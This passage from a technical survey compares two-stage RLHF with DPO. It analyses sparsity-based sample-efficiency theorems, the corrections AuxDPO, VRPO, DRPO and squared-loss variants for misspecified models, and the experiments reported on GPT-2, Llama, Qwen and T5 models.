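Two-stage RLHF learns this preference in its policy stage, which uses no labels. It samples responses and scores them with the reward model, which has already learned its one number, and those starting with C usually score well. DPO has to infer the same preference from the raters' choices, which means estimating about 1,000 unknowns if there are 1,000 possible first tokens, each with its own weight. When reward differences are small and both methods have plenty of data, the dimension-based rates in the previous section then imply that DPO's expected regularized gap is about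 1,000 times that of RLHF.

This advantage depends on a reward model that ignores the first token. If the reward model also had a free score for each first token, it would have as many unknowns as the policy, and the two methods would again agree. To show an advantage with equally large models, Shi and colleagues need some reason why training the reward model would produce the simple reward rather than a complicated one.

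### Shi and colleagues' two-token task

They use *sparsity*. A weight vector is $k$-sparse if at most $k$ of its $d$ entries are nonzero. In their task, a response consists of two tokens $a$ and $b$, and the true reward is

$$\frac{r^*(a,b)}{\beta}=u^\top\psi(a)+\psi_1(a,b).$$

Here $\psi(a)$ is a vector of $d$ features of the first token, $u$ is a $k$-sparse vector, and $\psi_1(a,b)$ is the first of $d$ features of the pair. The reward model and the policy use the same features and each have $d$ weights per position. The reward model sums its weighted features over the two positions. The policy uses its weighted features to adjust the reference probabilities at each position, then normalizes.

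The appendix to the paper defines the pair feature as

$$\psi_1(a,b)=\psi_1(b)+v^\top\psi(a),$$

where $v$ is a dense vector, meaning that most of its entries are nonzero. After the first token, $v^\top\psi(a)$ raises the score of every possible second token equally, so it cancels when the policy normalizes. The policy can account for this part of the reward only when it chooses the first token. Shi and colleagues let the reference policy choose the second token in the same way whatever the first token was. The soft value of the first token is then

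$$\frac{Q(a)}{\beta}=(u+v)^\top\psi(a)+\text{constant}.$$

So the correct first-token weights are $u$ for the reward model, which is sparse, and $u+v$ for the policy, which is dense.

The proof makes three further simplifications. Both methods start with the correct second-token weights and estimate only the first-token weights. Raters compare only responses that repeat a token, such as $aa$ against $a'a'$. The reward model is fitted with an *$\ell_1$ penalty*, which adds a multiple of the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss and pushes most weights to exactly zero.

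Theorem 10 concerns the squared error in the learned reward differences, averaged over the pairs in the dataset. With high probability, the penalized reward model's error is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\log d}{n}},$$

while DPO's is at least of order $d/n$.

*Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) proves the upper bound and shows that the best possible rate for a sparse reward is $k\log(d/k)/n$. The estimator that achieves this rate has to try every set of $k$ features, which is infeasible for 10 features out of 1,000. The $\ell_1$ penalty makes the problem tractable, but its guaranteed rate is slower.

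Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) prove the lower bound in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*. They show that every method of estimating $d$ scores from comparisons has an expected error of at least order $d/n$ for some true scores, and that maximum likelihood achieves this rate.

### How far the bounds separate

An upper bound for one method and a lower bound for the other show a gap only if the upper bound is smaller. Ignoring constants, that requires

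$$\sqrt{\frac{k\log d}{n}}<\frac dn, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n<\frac{d^2}{k\log d}.$$

With 1,000 features, of which 10 matter, the limit is about 14,500 comparisons.

| Comparisons | Penalized reward model, at most | DPO, at least | Penalized reward model, faster rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.26 | 1.0 | 0.069 |
| 10,000 | 0.083 | 0.10 | 0.0069 |
| 100,000 | 0.026 | 0.010 | 0.00069 |

At 100,000 comparisons, the upper bound for RLHF is above the lower bound for DPO, so the theorem no longer shows that either method is better, though DPO may still be worse. The last column uses a second theorem by Yao and colleagues, with a rate of $k\log d/n$. If the comparisons carry enough information about every sparse combination of features, as this theorem requires, the reward model's bound is smaller by a factor of about 14 at any sample size.

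Theorem 11 converts these errors into losses of regularized value. Apart from factors that depend on the features in the data, RLHF loses at most order $(k\log d/n)^{1/4}$ and DPO loses at least order $d/n$. In the same example, RLHF's upper bound is below DPO's lower bound only with fewer than about 2,400 comparisons. The fourth root arises because the proof bounds RLHF's loss by the size of the reward error and DPO's by its square, the same mismatch as in Nika and colleagues' comparison. The policy class here contains the optimal policy for the learned reward, so the squared bound from the section on small reward classes also applies to RLHF. That bound replaces the fourth root with a square root and raises the limit back to about 14,500 comparisons.

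The bounds also include constant factors. When reward differences never exceed 1, Yao and colleagues' values make this factor about 20 for the slower rate and several thousand for the faster one. The numbers in the table therefore show how the bounds scale, but they don't predict the actual error.

There is also a problem with the scale of the features. Shi and colleagues assume that no feature vector is longer than a fixed $L$. Write $\Sigma$ for the average of $(\psi(a)-\psi(a'))(\psi(a)-\psi(a'))^\top$ over the dataset. The lower bound needs $n$ to be at least a constant times $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^{-1})$, which they assume grows no faster than $d$. But the trace of $\Sigma$ is at most $4L^2$, and for any such matrix

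$$\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^{-1})\ \ge\ \frac{d^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}\ \ge\ \frac{d^2}{4L^2}.$$

With a fixed $L$, the two assumptions therefore conflict once $d$ is large. The lower bound then needs on the order of $d^2$ comparisons, which eventually exceeds the limit of $d^2/(k\log d)$, so the bounds don't separate at any sample size. This requirement reflects more than a weakness of the proof. If $L$ is 1, the weight vector has length at most 1, and the data cover all 1,000 features evenly, then ignoring the labels and guessing the same reward for every response gives a squared error of at most 0.004, which is below both the 0.26 and the 1.0 in the first row of the table.

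The assumptions are compatible if $L$ grows like $\sqrt d$, so that each feature keeps an ordinary size. But the constants in both bounds worsen exponentially with the largest reward difference that the classes allow, which could exceed 30 with 1,000 features. A sharper proof could probably rely on typical differences, which stay moderate, but the published theorem doesn't establish the separation at this scale.

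### Could a penalized DPO do as well?

Theorem 10 compares a penalized reward model with DPO, so the penalty might explain the gap. To check, write $w_R$ and $w_P$ for the first-token weights of the reward model and the policy. For a comparison of $aa$ with $a'a'$, the differences in reward and implicit reward, divided by beta, are

$$(w_R+v+e_1)^\top\big(\psi(a)-\psi(a')\big) \quad\text{and}\quad (w_P+e_1)^\top\big(\psi(a)-\psi(a')\big),$$

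where $e_1$ picks out the first feature. If $w_P=w_R+v$, the two are equal. The reward class and the implicit reward class are therefore the same, and without a penalty the two methods return the same policy from any dataset. With many comparisons, the squared error of both is at least about $4d/n$, whatever the true weights are. The whole separation comes from the penalty.

DPO can also penalize the absolute size of $w_P$, but this helps less because the correct $w_P$ is dense. Yao and colleagues' slower bound is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, which can be $\sqrt{d/k}$ times larger for a dense vector than for a sparse one of the same Euclidean length, a factor of 10 in the example. The disadvantage is smaller if the entries of $v$ are tiny, since the bound depends on their total size, not their number.

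A better choice is to penalize the distance from $v$:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(w_P)+\gamma\,\|w_P-v\|_1 .$$

Substituting $w_P=w_R+v$ turns this into the penalized reward-model problem. DPO with this penalty therefore returns the same policy as two-stage RLHF, with the same error. Shi and colleagues' Lemma 4 covers penalties centred on a known vector, and they use it for the reward model.

This seems to contradict the formal version of Theorem 10, which gives the lower bound for "any estimator" of the DPO weights. But the bound from Shah and colleagues is a worst case over all weights up to a given length, for estimators that have no information about $v$. Both models receive $v$ as part of the features, and the reward model benefits from it through $\psi_1(a,b)$. An estimator that uses $v$ only has to estimate a sparse unknown, so the worst case no longer applies. Also, each estimator has some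 hard environment, but which one depends on the estimator, because for any fixed environment some estimator could return the right weights by luck.

The reward is sparse only because of this feature. Written in terms of the two tokens' own features, it is

$$\frac{r^*(a,b)}{\beta}=(u+v)^\top\psi(a)+\psi_1(b),$$

so raters care about most features of the first token. The reward model has few weights to learn because $\psi_1(a,b)$ already contains the dense part.

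Changing a sign reverses the result. Let the pair feature be $\psi_1(b)-v^\top\psi(a)$, and let the true first-token weights of the reward be $u+v$. The dense parts now cancel in the reward, so raters care only about the few features in $u$ and one feature of the second token. But the reward model's correct weights are still dense, while the soft value gives the policy the sparse weights $u$. An ordinary $\ell_1$ penalty would now help DPO much more than the reward model. The construction therefore shows that the choice of features can favour either method, but not that the features of real language models favour RLHF.

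In *DDO-RM*, Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) use Shi and colleagues' theory to motivate a new policy stage. They too are cautious, calling the separation results "deliberately stylized" and concluding only that a reward can sometimes be statistically simpler than the policy it implies.

The example with tokens A, B and C gives a better reason to expect an advantage for RLHF, because the policy's extra complexity there comes from the reference policy, as it would in a real language model. DPO could avoid needing extra labels in that example too, if developers computed the soft values from the reference policy and trained only the one remaining parameter. But for long responses, computing the soft values exactly means summing over every possible continuation. The policy stage of RLHF approximates the result by sampling. So RLHF's practical advantage may be that it makes a simple reward easy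 to use, even though a suitably constrained DPO would need no more labels.

Pretrained features could also make the policy easier to learn. A language model's internal state already contains information about what is likely to come next. If the soft value is a simple function of that information, the policy has little more to learn than the reward model.

### Do ordinary reward models find sparse rewards?

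Standard reward models have no $\ell_1$ penalty, and Shi and colleagues list none for the reward models in their experiments with reduced data. To test how much a penalty helps, Yao and colleagues trained reward models on human preference data with and without an $\ell_1$ penalty on the last layer, then measured how often each model scored the chosen response higher than the rejected one.

When only the last layer of Llama-3.2-1B was trained, which has 2,048 features, the sparsity penalty raised accuracy by at least 3%. When all the layers of this model or the much smaller Pythia-70M were trained, the gain was 0.9%. A reward model trained on fixed features without the penalty therefore misses some of the benefit of sparsity. The gain may be smaller with full training because the network can build a few useful features of its own.

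The penalized models used about 4.5% of the features after 800 comparisons and 7.5% after 3,200. This increase is expected because the penalty weakens as the dataset grows, but it means the experiment doesn't identify a fixed small set of features behind human preferences. Yao and colleagues did not train policies on these rewards and left the extension to DPO for future work.

Training without a penalty can still favour some solutions over others. In a linear model, gradient descent from zero tends towards weights with a small Euclidean norm, which need not be sparse. Rotating the features would rotate the solution with them, so this kind of training has no built-in bias towards a few large weights over many small ones.

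The starting point may matter more. In the two-token task, a reward model with first-token weights of zero already includes the dense part through its pair feature, so it only has to learn $u$. A policy with weights of zero chooses its first token as the reference policy does, so it has to learn $u+v$. If training stops early, RLHF could keep an advantage even without a penalty. This advantage again comes from the pair feature, and DPO would have it instead if the sign were changed.

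### The conjecture about simple rewards

Swamy and colleagues conjecture that judging a response is often simpler than producing one. They also conjecture that training finds simple reward functions from fewer comparisons than complicated ones, even when the reward model and the policy can express the same functions. If both conjectures hold, two-stage RLHF would search only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies.

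Their Theorem 3.1 makes the second half of this precise. The simple rewards can be any subset of the reward class. The theorem shows that RLHF returns the maximum-likelihood policy among those optimal for a simple reward if the reward stage picks the best-fitting simple reward, the policy class contains the optimal policy for that reward, and the implicit reward of the best-fitting policy in the restricted search is simple. Like their first equivalence theorem, this one has no reference policy.

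The subset is arbitrary, so the proof would also work for a set of very complicated rewards. The theorem describes what RLHF computes if the reward stage stays within the subset. It doesn't show that ordinary training stays there, or that staying there reduces the number of comparisons needed. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that when the two classes match, there are as many candidate rewards as candidate policies, so by the standard argument from class size, both methods should need the same amount of data. They therefore rely on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions first, and cite several proposed explanations for it without choosing one.

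Shi and colleagues present their two-token task as support for this conjecture. The task shows that a preference for small weights can make a reward easier to learn than the policy it implies, even when the classes match. But they impose that preference with an $\ell_1$ penalty, and the features determine which method it helps. For the conjecture to hold, both the preference and features that make it favor reward learning would have to arise in real networks without being imposed, and no theorem shows that they do. The conjecture also implies that any advantage from simplicity should vanish with unlimited data, because enough comparisons would determine the policy directly. A gap that remained however much data developers collected would need another explanation, such as a policy class that is too small.

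## Can either method be corrected for misspecification?

When the policy class is too small, DPO can return a poor policy even with unlimited data. Two-stage RLHF avoids this by training a separate, richer reward model. If a different one-step loss could reach the policy that two-stage RLHF finds, the problem would be the standard DPO loss rather than one-step fitting. Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, an attempt at such a loss, alongside their critique of DPO.

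### Rewards that lead RLHF to the same policy

Close to the reference policy, the policy stage of RLHF uses a reward $r$ only through the average $\mathbb E[g\,r]$, where $g$ is the gradient of a response's log-probability and the average is over responses from the reference. Two rewards therefore lead to the same policy exactly when their difference $\delta$ satisfies

$$\mathbb E[g\,\delta]=0.$$

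This is Lemma 6 of Gopalan and colleagues, and the functions $\delta$ that satisfy it form a *null space*. Any reward splits into a linearized implicit reward, which determines the policy, and a member of the null space, which does not affect it. DPO fits the labels using only the implicit reward, so the null-space part distorts the fit.

In the reversal example, with rewards of 1, 2 and 0, the gradients are 1, −1 and 0, so $\delta$ is in the null space when it gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ the same value. The reward splits into

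$$(1,\,2,\,0)=(-0.5,\;0.5,\;0)+(1.5,\;1.5,\;0).$$

The $(-0.5, 0.5, 0)$ component is the implicit reward at $\theta=-0.5/\beta$, the value RLHF approaches when $\beta$ is large. The $(1.5, 1.5, 0)$ component is the amount by which $y_1$ and $y_2$ are better than $y_3$ on average, which this policy class can't use near the reference policy.

AuxDPO adds an auxiliary variable $\delta(x,y)$ to the implicit reward of every response and fits $\theta$ and $\delta$ together, with $\delta$ confined to the null space. The sum can match any reward, at least to first order, so the fit is exact and the number of labels per pair no longer matters. Gopalan and colleagues tested this with 50 comparisons of $y_1$ with $y_3$ and five of each remaining pair. DPO gave $\theta=0.40$ and an expected reward of 0.90, below the reference policy's 1. AuxDPO gave $\theta=-0.50$ and an expected reward of 1.20, and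 it reached the same policy when every pair had the same number of comparisons.

### What the guarantee covers

Proposition 9 states that for any tolerance, AuxDPO's solution matches the RLHF optimum to within that tolerance once $\beta$ is large enough. Taken literally, this guarantee is weak because RLHF itself moves the parameters by an amount of order $1/\beta$, so for large $\beta$ the untrained reference policy and DPO's solution are also within the tolerance.

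The argument behind this claim supports a more useful one, that AuxDPO's step differs from RLHF's only by order $1/\beta^2$, while DPO's step can be wrong at order $1/\beta$, as it is when DPO moves in the wrong direction.

At moderate values of beta, AuxDPO performs worse than RLHF. At a beta of 1, which corresponds to the published test, AuxDPO has a regularized value of 1.121, compared with 1.109 for DPO with equal counts and 1.154 for RLHF. It therefore closes about a quarter of the gap between DPO and RLHF.

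AuxDPO does not narrow the gap in Shi and colleagues' example, where the rewards are 1, 1 and 0. That reward lies entirely in the null space, so AuxDPO attributes all of it to $\delta$ and, like DPO, returns the reference policy at every beta.

This happens because AuxDPO computes the null space at the reference policy. At the exact RLHF optimum, the part of the reward that the policy does not express must satisfy the same kind of condition, but with gradients and averages taken at the trained policy. Recomputing the null space during training would fix this, but it would require sampling from the current policy, and avoiding that is one of DPO's main attractions.

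### AuxDPO on language models

With $n$ comparisons, AuxDPO has $2n$ auxiliary variables, one for each response in the dataset, and a penalty replaces the exact constraint:

$$-\frac1n\sum_i\log\sigma\big(\hat r_{w,i}+\delta_{w,i}-\hat r_{l,i}-\delta_{l,i}\big)+\lambda\,\Big\|\frac1{2n}\sum_i\big(\delta_{w,i}\,g_{w,i}+\delta_{l,i}\,g_{l,i}\big)\Big\|^2 .$$

$w$ and $l$ mark the preferred and rejected responses. The penalty estimates $\mathbb E[g\,\delta]$ only if the responses come from the reference policy. The responses in UltraFeedback, the public dataset that Gopalan and colleagues use for half their tests, come from other models.

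If a model has more parameters than the dataset has responses, the gradients will usually be linearly independent, so the sum is exactly zero only if $\delta$ is zero. An exact constraint would then turn AuxDPO back into DPO. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues apply the penalty to each small batch, add a term that rewards large auxiliary variables to avoid this solution, and cap the variables' size. The method they ran on language models is therefore only loosely related to the one in Proposition 9.

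It nevertheless did well. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B gave the correct answer on MMLU-Pro, a test of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. IPO and DPOP are variants of DPO. IPO uses a squared loss, and DPOP adds a penalty when training makes preferred responses less likely.

| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro questions |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
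| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPOP | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

Gopalan and colleagues also measured how often a model scored the preferred response above the rejected one on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. With UltraFeedback as the training data, AuxDPO raised this accuracy over the base model's by 32% for Llama-3.1-8B, 43% for Llama-3.2-1B and 18% for Qwen3-0.6B. DPO raised it by 14% for each Llama model and lowered it by 8% for Qwen. However, IPO beat AuxDPO on MMLU-Pro for the UltraFeedback-trained Llama-3.2-1B.

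If a small policy class causes DPO's problems, AuxDPO's advantage should grow as the class shrinks. Gopalan and colleagues varied the share of layers they trained, with 20 random seeds per setting. They report a significant advantage in the most restricted settings, where they trained only the last layer or a small add-on to it, which fits the theory. But a free offset for every response also reduces the influence of pairs that the model already fits, so some of the gain could come from smaller updates. Their ablations don't include a run with the offsets but without the null-space penalty, which would separate the two explanations.

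The experiments can't show whether AuxDPO matches RLHF in practice, because neither the main tables nor the appendix includes a two-stage baseline. AuxDPO also needs the reference model's gradient for every response, and on most of the GPUs used for the 8-billion-parameter model it reserved 81 GiB of memory, compared with 26 GiB for DPO.

### Reducing noise with a known reference policy

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents *variance-reduced preference optimization* (VRPO), which is designed for preference models that are wrong and works with either two-stage RLHF or DPO. VRPO is meant to reach the same policy as the uncorrected method with fewer labels, whereas AuxDPO changes the policy that training converges to.

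VRPO needs to know the policy that produced the response pairs, and it needs an auxiliary preference model that is more flexible than the one it is helping. The auxiliary model might allow cycles, for example. Write $\ell_\theta$ for the usual loss on a labelled pair, and $\bar\ell_\theta$ for the average loss over both possible labels, weighted by the probabilities that the auxiliary model gives them. VRPO minimizes

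$$\frac1n\sum_i\Big[\ell_\theta(x_i,y_i,y_i',z_i)-\bar\ell_\theta(x_i,y_i,y_i')+\mathbb E_{u,u'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,\bar\ell_\theta(x_i,u,u')\Big],$$

where $z_i$ is the label. The subtracted term is the loss that the auxiliary model predicts for the pair in the dataset. The added term is its prediction averaged over all pairs that the reference policy could have produced. If the dataset's pairs do come from that policy, the two terms cancel on average, so they add no bias even when the auxiliary model is poor.

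An estimate from a finite dataset varies because raters are inconsistent and because the pairs are sampled at random. VRPO removes the variation from sampling pairs. According to Theorem 5.2, the reduction in variance depends on how much the loss gradient, averaged over possible labels, differs between pairs. If the model is correct, this average is zero for every pair at the true parameters, so VRPO doesn't reduce the variance. Under misspecification, the average differs between pairs, so drawing too many of one kind shifts the estimate.

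A perfect auxiliary model cuts the variance of DPO's estimate by 15% for rewards of 1, 2 and 0 with the one-parameter policy, a beta of 1 and pairs from the uniform reference. Collecting about 18% more labels would have the same effect on the variance. But DPO still converges to the same policy as before, at $\theta\approx-0.43$.

In Theorem 5.3, likewise, the expected gap in unregularized value is the gap of the limiting policy plus a term proportional to the variance, and VRPO reduces only the variance term. The theorem also assumes that the limiting policy has the highest expected reward in its class. That assumption fails in this example, because expected reward keeps rising as $\theta$ falls below −0.43. Ye and colleagues call the assumption restrictive and offer a version without it. That version adds a bias term and bounds only its size, not its sign, so lower variance does not guarantee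 a better policy.

Theorem 5.1 shows that VRPO still finds the right parameters when developers have the wrong reference policy, provided the auxiliary model is correct and the main model is correctly specified. The main model must be correctly specified because the added term averages over pairs from whatever policy developers supply, and a misspecified model's best fit depends on those pairs. This dependence could be useful in the reversal example. With a correct auxiliary model and a uniform policy in the added term, the loss would behave as if the label counts were equal, and DPO would no longer move the wrong way.

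Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset of dialogues, with GPT-4o-mini as judge. The judge preferred VRPO's responses to DPO's in 78% to 81% of cases, depending on the sampling temperature. The gains were modest in a summarization task, which Ye and colleagues attribute to a misspecified reference model. They also compared corrected and ordinary two-stage RLHF on the dialogues, using PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for the policy stage. The corrected version won 48% to 64% of comparisons.

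Variance reduction seems too small an effect to explain an 80% win rate, and a synthetic experiment in the VRPO paper suggests another cause. The experiment used correctly specified models and an auxiliary model built from DPO's own learned reward. In theory, VRPO should then have matched DPO, but it earned a higher reward. A suspected explanation in the paper is that DPO had fitted the preferences badly, which would be an optimization error. The judge may also have favoured longer answers. In one published sample, it preferred VRPO's response for its extra background, although that background wrongly described "Meta" as the Greek word for metamorphosis.

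### Staying right if one of two models is right

In a later paper, *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, much the same group (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) drops the reward altogether and maximizes a policy's *total preference*, the probability that raters prefer its response to one from the reference policy. This probability exists whether or not preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model.

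Developers have two ways to estimate how often a new policy's responses would beat those in the dataset. The direct method samples responses from the new policy and uses a fitted preference model to predict how often they would win, so it fails if that model is wrong. Importance sampling uses only the real labels and weights each response by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference policy, so it fails if the assumed reference policy is wrong.

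The *doubly robust* estimator starts from the direct estimate and uses importance sampling to correct it. For a pair $(y,y')$ with label $z$, which is 1 if $y$ wins and 0 otherwise, the correction is

$$\frac12\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\hat\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)}\right]\big(z-\hat g(x,y,y')\big),$$

where $\hat g$ is the fitted probability that $y$ wins. If $\hat g$ is right, the second factor averages to zero and the weights don't matter. If the weights are right, the correction removes the error in $\hat g$ exactly.

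In the example of A and B, raters prefer A 73% of the time and the reference produces each half the time. A policy that always produces A has a total preference of $\tfrac12\times0.5+\tfrac12\times0.73\approx0.616$. With unlimited data, the estimators give the following.

| What is wrong | Direct method | Importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.616 | 0.616 | 0.616 |
| Preference model says 50% for every pair | 0.500 | 0.616 | 0.616 |
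| Assumed reference produces A 25% of the time | 0.616 | 1.231 | 0.616 |
| Both | 0.500 | 1.231 | 0.731 |

By Theorem 2, the bias is at most proportional to the product of the two models' errors. If both errors shrink fast enough as data accumulate, the estimator also reaches the lowest possible variance for this problem.

Doubly robust preference optimization (DRPO) then looks for the policy that maximizes the estimated total preference minus beta times the KL divergence. Theorem 5 bounds its gap in total preference from the best policy in the class by

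$$O\!\left(\beta+\sqrt{\frac vn}+\frac vn+e_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e_g\right),$$

where $v$ measures the size of the policy class, and $e_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $e_g$ are the errors of the reference and preference models. The theorem does not assume the Bradley–Terry model, or that the class contains the best of all policies. It does assume that no policy in the class makes any response more than a fixed multiple as likely as the reference does. Long responses strain that assumption, because a policy that makes each of 100 tokens 10% more likely multiplies the probability of the whole response by about 14,000. In practice, Xu and colleagues clip the ratio, which brings back some bias.

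DRPO samples from the policy during training, so it resembles two-stage RLHF more than it resembles DPO, and it shares RLHF's advantage when the policy class is small. In Shi and colleagues' example, each good response has a total preference 0.231 higher than the bad one. DRPO therefore behaves like RLHF with rewards of 0.231 and 0, and it moves away from the reference policy when beta is below 0.077. With accurate estimates and a beta of 0.05, it produces one good response 99% of the time.

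Total preference is a different target from reward, though. For A and B at a beta of 0.5, the best policy for DRPO produces A 61% of the time, against 88% for RLHF, so the same beta has a different effect in each method. DRPO does not resolve cycles either. In the earlier cycle with unequal response frequencies, it favours $y_1$, as both standard methods do.

Xu and colleagues also compare the three methods when the Bradley–Terry model holds and the policy class contains the policy with the highest expected reward. Apart from terms in beta and the sample size, Theorem 7's bound on the gap in expected reward grows with the reward error $e_r$ for two-stage RLHF, with $e_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for DPO, and with the product $e_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e_r$ for DRPO. Xu and colleagues conclude that DRPO's gap is likely to be the smallest.

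These are all upper bounds, and DPO's can be far above its actual loss. Suppose developers give DPO a reference that produces A 25% of the time when the real one produces it 50% of the time. The error $e_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is then one half. But with unlimited labels and a beta of 0.1, DPO still learns the reward difference of 1, produces A 99.99% of the time and loses almost nothing. A summary table in the paper marks DPO as robust to a misspecified reward model because it doesn't train one. But the same error appears in DPO as a policy class that is too small, which Theorem 7 rules out by assumption.

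The most informative comparison is between DRPO and PPO with the same reward model on the Helpful and Harmless dialogues, where a GPT-4o judge preferred DRPO's response 57% of the time. That version of DRPO performed about as well as DPO, and a version with a more general preference model did best. On summaries of Reddit posts, where Xu and colleagues consider the reference policy misspecified, DRPO beat both PPO and DPO, and its win rates against seven variants of DPO ranged from 57.5% to 98.5%.

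### Changing the shape of the loss

A simpler correction keeps one-step fitting and replaces only the logistic function. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) analyse a family of such losses in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*. Let $z$ be the amount by which the log-ratio of the preferred response exceeds that of the rejected one. DPO's loss is $\log(1+e^{-\beta z})$, which keeps falling as $z$ grows. IPO's squared loss, $(\beta z-1)^2$, is smallest at $z=1/\beta$ and rises beyond it.

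The analysis compares the learned policy with the policy in the class that minimizes the expected loss on every pair at once. For DPO under the Bradley–Terry model, this benchmark is the best regularized policy. The main theorem assumes that the class contains such a policy, which is a form of realizability. An appendix relaxes this assumption and requires only a policy whose expected loss is close to the minimum on every pair.

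We learn little from the relaxed version about the failures in earlier sections, because the benchmark can fail along with the method. For rewards of 1, 1 and 0 with the one-parameter policy class, the reference policy comes closest to the minimum on every pair. DPO returns the reference policy, so it matches the benchmark even though the class contains a much better policy.

Theorem 3.6 bounds the KL divergence from the benchmark to the learned policy by

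$$\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{c}}+\sqrt{\frac{C\epsilon}{c}}+\frac{e^{R}}{2}\cdot\frac{C\epsilon}{c}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the excess loss, $C$ measures how poorly the data cover the benchmark policy's responses, $R$ limits the size of $z$, and $c$ is the curvature of the loss. Where a loss is nearly flat, a policy can have a large error even if its excess loss is tiny. The logistic loss flattens exponentially as $z$ grows, while the squared loss has the same curvature everywhere.

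Agarwal and colleagues tested both losses by training a 770-million-parameter T5 model to summarize Reddit posts, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra as judge. Performance improved at a similar rate at first. With DPO's logistic loss, it peaked after about 2,000 of 20,000 steps and then collapsed, as the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses fell sharply. With the squared loss, it stayed near its peak. At the end of training, the average $z$ was 73 with the logistic loss and 4.7 with the squared loss, and the reported curvatures in $\beta z$ were 0.00066 and 2.0. The theorem uses curvature in $z$, which is smaller by a factor of $\beta^2$, so the contrast is even greater.

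The direction of the result fits the theorem, but the bound can't explain its size, since $e^{73}$ is about $10^{31}$. A simpler explanation is the one-sided labels described earlier, which affect reward models as well as DPO. The squared loss avoids this problem by giving $z$ a finite target. If this explanation is right, stopping DPO at 2,000 steps would have avoided most of the damage.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) finds a similar benefit in a different setting, online reinforcement learning with observed rewards. It proves that three algorithms that fit log-ratios by squared loss preserve coverage.

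A drawback of the squared loss is that it assumes preference probabilities rise linearly with reward, because it fits $\beta z$ to $2p-1$, where $p$ is the share of raters who prefer the response. If A beats B 73% of the time, the fitted difference is 0.46 instead of the Bradley–Terry difference of 1. For Bradley–Terry rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the target differences are 0.46 between neighbours and 0.76 between the extremes. The two smaller differences sum to 0.92 rather than 0.76, so even an unrestricted policy is misspecified. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the linear model is less realistic.

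IPO's squared loss also doesn't correct for a policy class that is too small. In Gopalan and colleagues' test with unbalanced labels, IPO moved the wrong way, as DPO did, though less far, and its expected reward was 0.97. The two losses go wrong under exactly the same label counts in that example because, at the reference policy, both gradients are proportional to how far each preference probability is from one half and therefore point in the same direction.

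### Which failures remain

The collapse late in training comes from the logistic loss, and a different one-step loss can prevent it. A one-step loss can also keep unbalanced labels from moving the policy in the wrong direction when the policy class is small, as AuxDPO does in the three-response example. Further from the reference policy, the RLHF optimum depends on which responses the trained policy produces, and none of the one-step losses here uses that information.

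| Correction | What it needs | What it addresses | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuxDPO | Reference-model gradients, on responses from the reference | Distortion from label counts when the policy class is small | The gap to RLHF at small beta; preferences that no reward fits |
| VRPO | The policy that produced the pairs, and a flexible preference model | Noise from the chance selection of pairs | The full bias of the misspecified model |
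| DRPO | A good reference policy or a good preference model, and samples during training | Errors in one of those two models | Cycles in preferences; poor coverage of long responses |
| Squared loss | Nothing extra | Log-ratios that grow without limit | Distortion from label counts; a poor match to Bradley–Terry preferences |

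## Which measured gaps between RLHF and DPO do these results explain?

A theorem about misspecification can explain a measured gap only if its assumptions held in the experiment. Most published comparisons report which method performed better without checking whether either model class was too small, so readers have to infer the cause from the outcome. One set of experiments tried to control whether those assumptions held.

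### A test built to match the theorems

Shi and colleagues ran the GPT-2-large tests cited in earlier sections. They used an existing reward model for harmlessness as the true reward. They trained policies on 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for training safe assistants, and evaluated them on 2,000, with three random seeds per setting.

| Reward given to RLHF | Policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
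| The true reward itself | All layers trained | RLHF pulls ahead of online DPO as the rewards are scaled up |
| The true reward itself | First half of the layers frozen | RLHF ahead |
| A model with only its last block and output layer trained | All layers trained | Online DPO ahead |
| The same weak model | First half of the layers frozen | Online DPO ahead |

All four results go in the direction the theory predicts, but the first two rows don't involve a learned reward. Shi and colleagues also replaced PPO with a squared-error loss on pairs sampled from the current policy. As shown earlier, this loss has the same gradient as the regularized value. Online DPO received exact preference probabilities, so the two methods had the same information. They also sampled pairs in the same way, and differed only in whether they fitted reward differences or probabilities.

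This means the first row isolates the effect of saturation. When two responses have unscaled rewards that differ by 1 and implicit rewards that are still equal, raising the scale from 0.4 to 4 makes the error that drives the update ten times as large for RLHF but only about five times as large for online DPO. The second row makes the same comparison with frozen layers. Most developers have to choose between DPO and RLHF with a reward learned from the same comparisons, and neither row shows how RLHF would perform in that case.

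In the last two rows, the cause may be the reward model's labels rather than its frozen layers. Training every layer of the reward model on the same labels would distinguish the two causes.

In a separate experiment on data efficiency, Shi and colleagues trained a reward model and a DPO policy from the same checkpoint on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, once with labels for the better response and once for the safer one. With fewer comparisons, the reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward on both kinds of label. Every model fitted at least 85% of its training labels. All models trained for three epochs except the reward model with all 9,000 safety comparisons, which trained for six.

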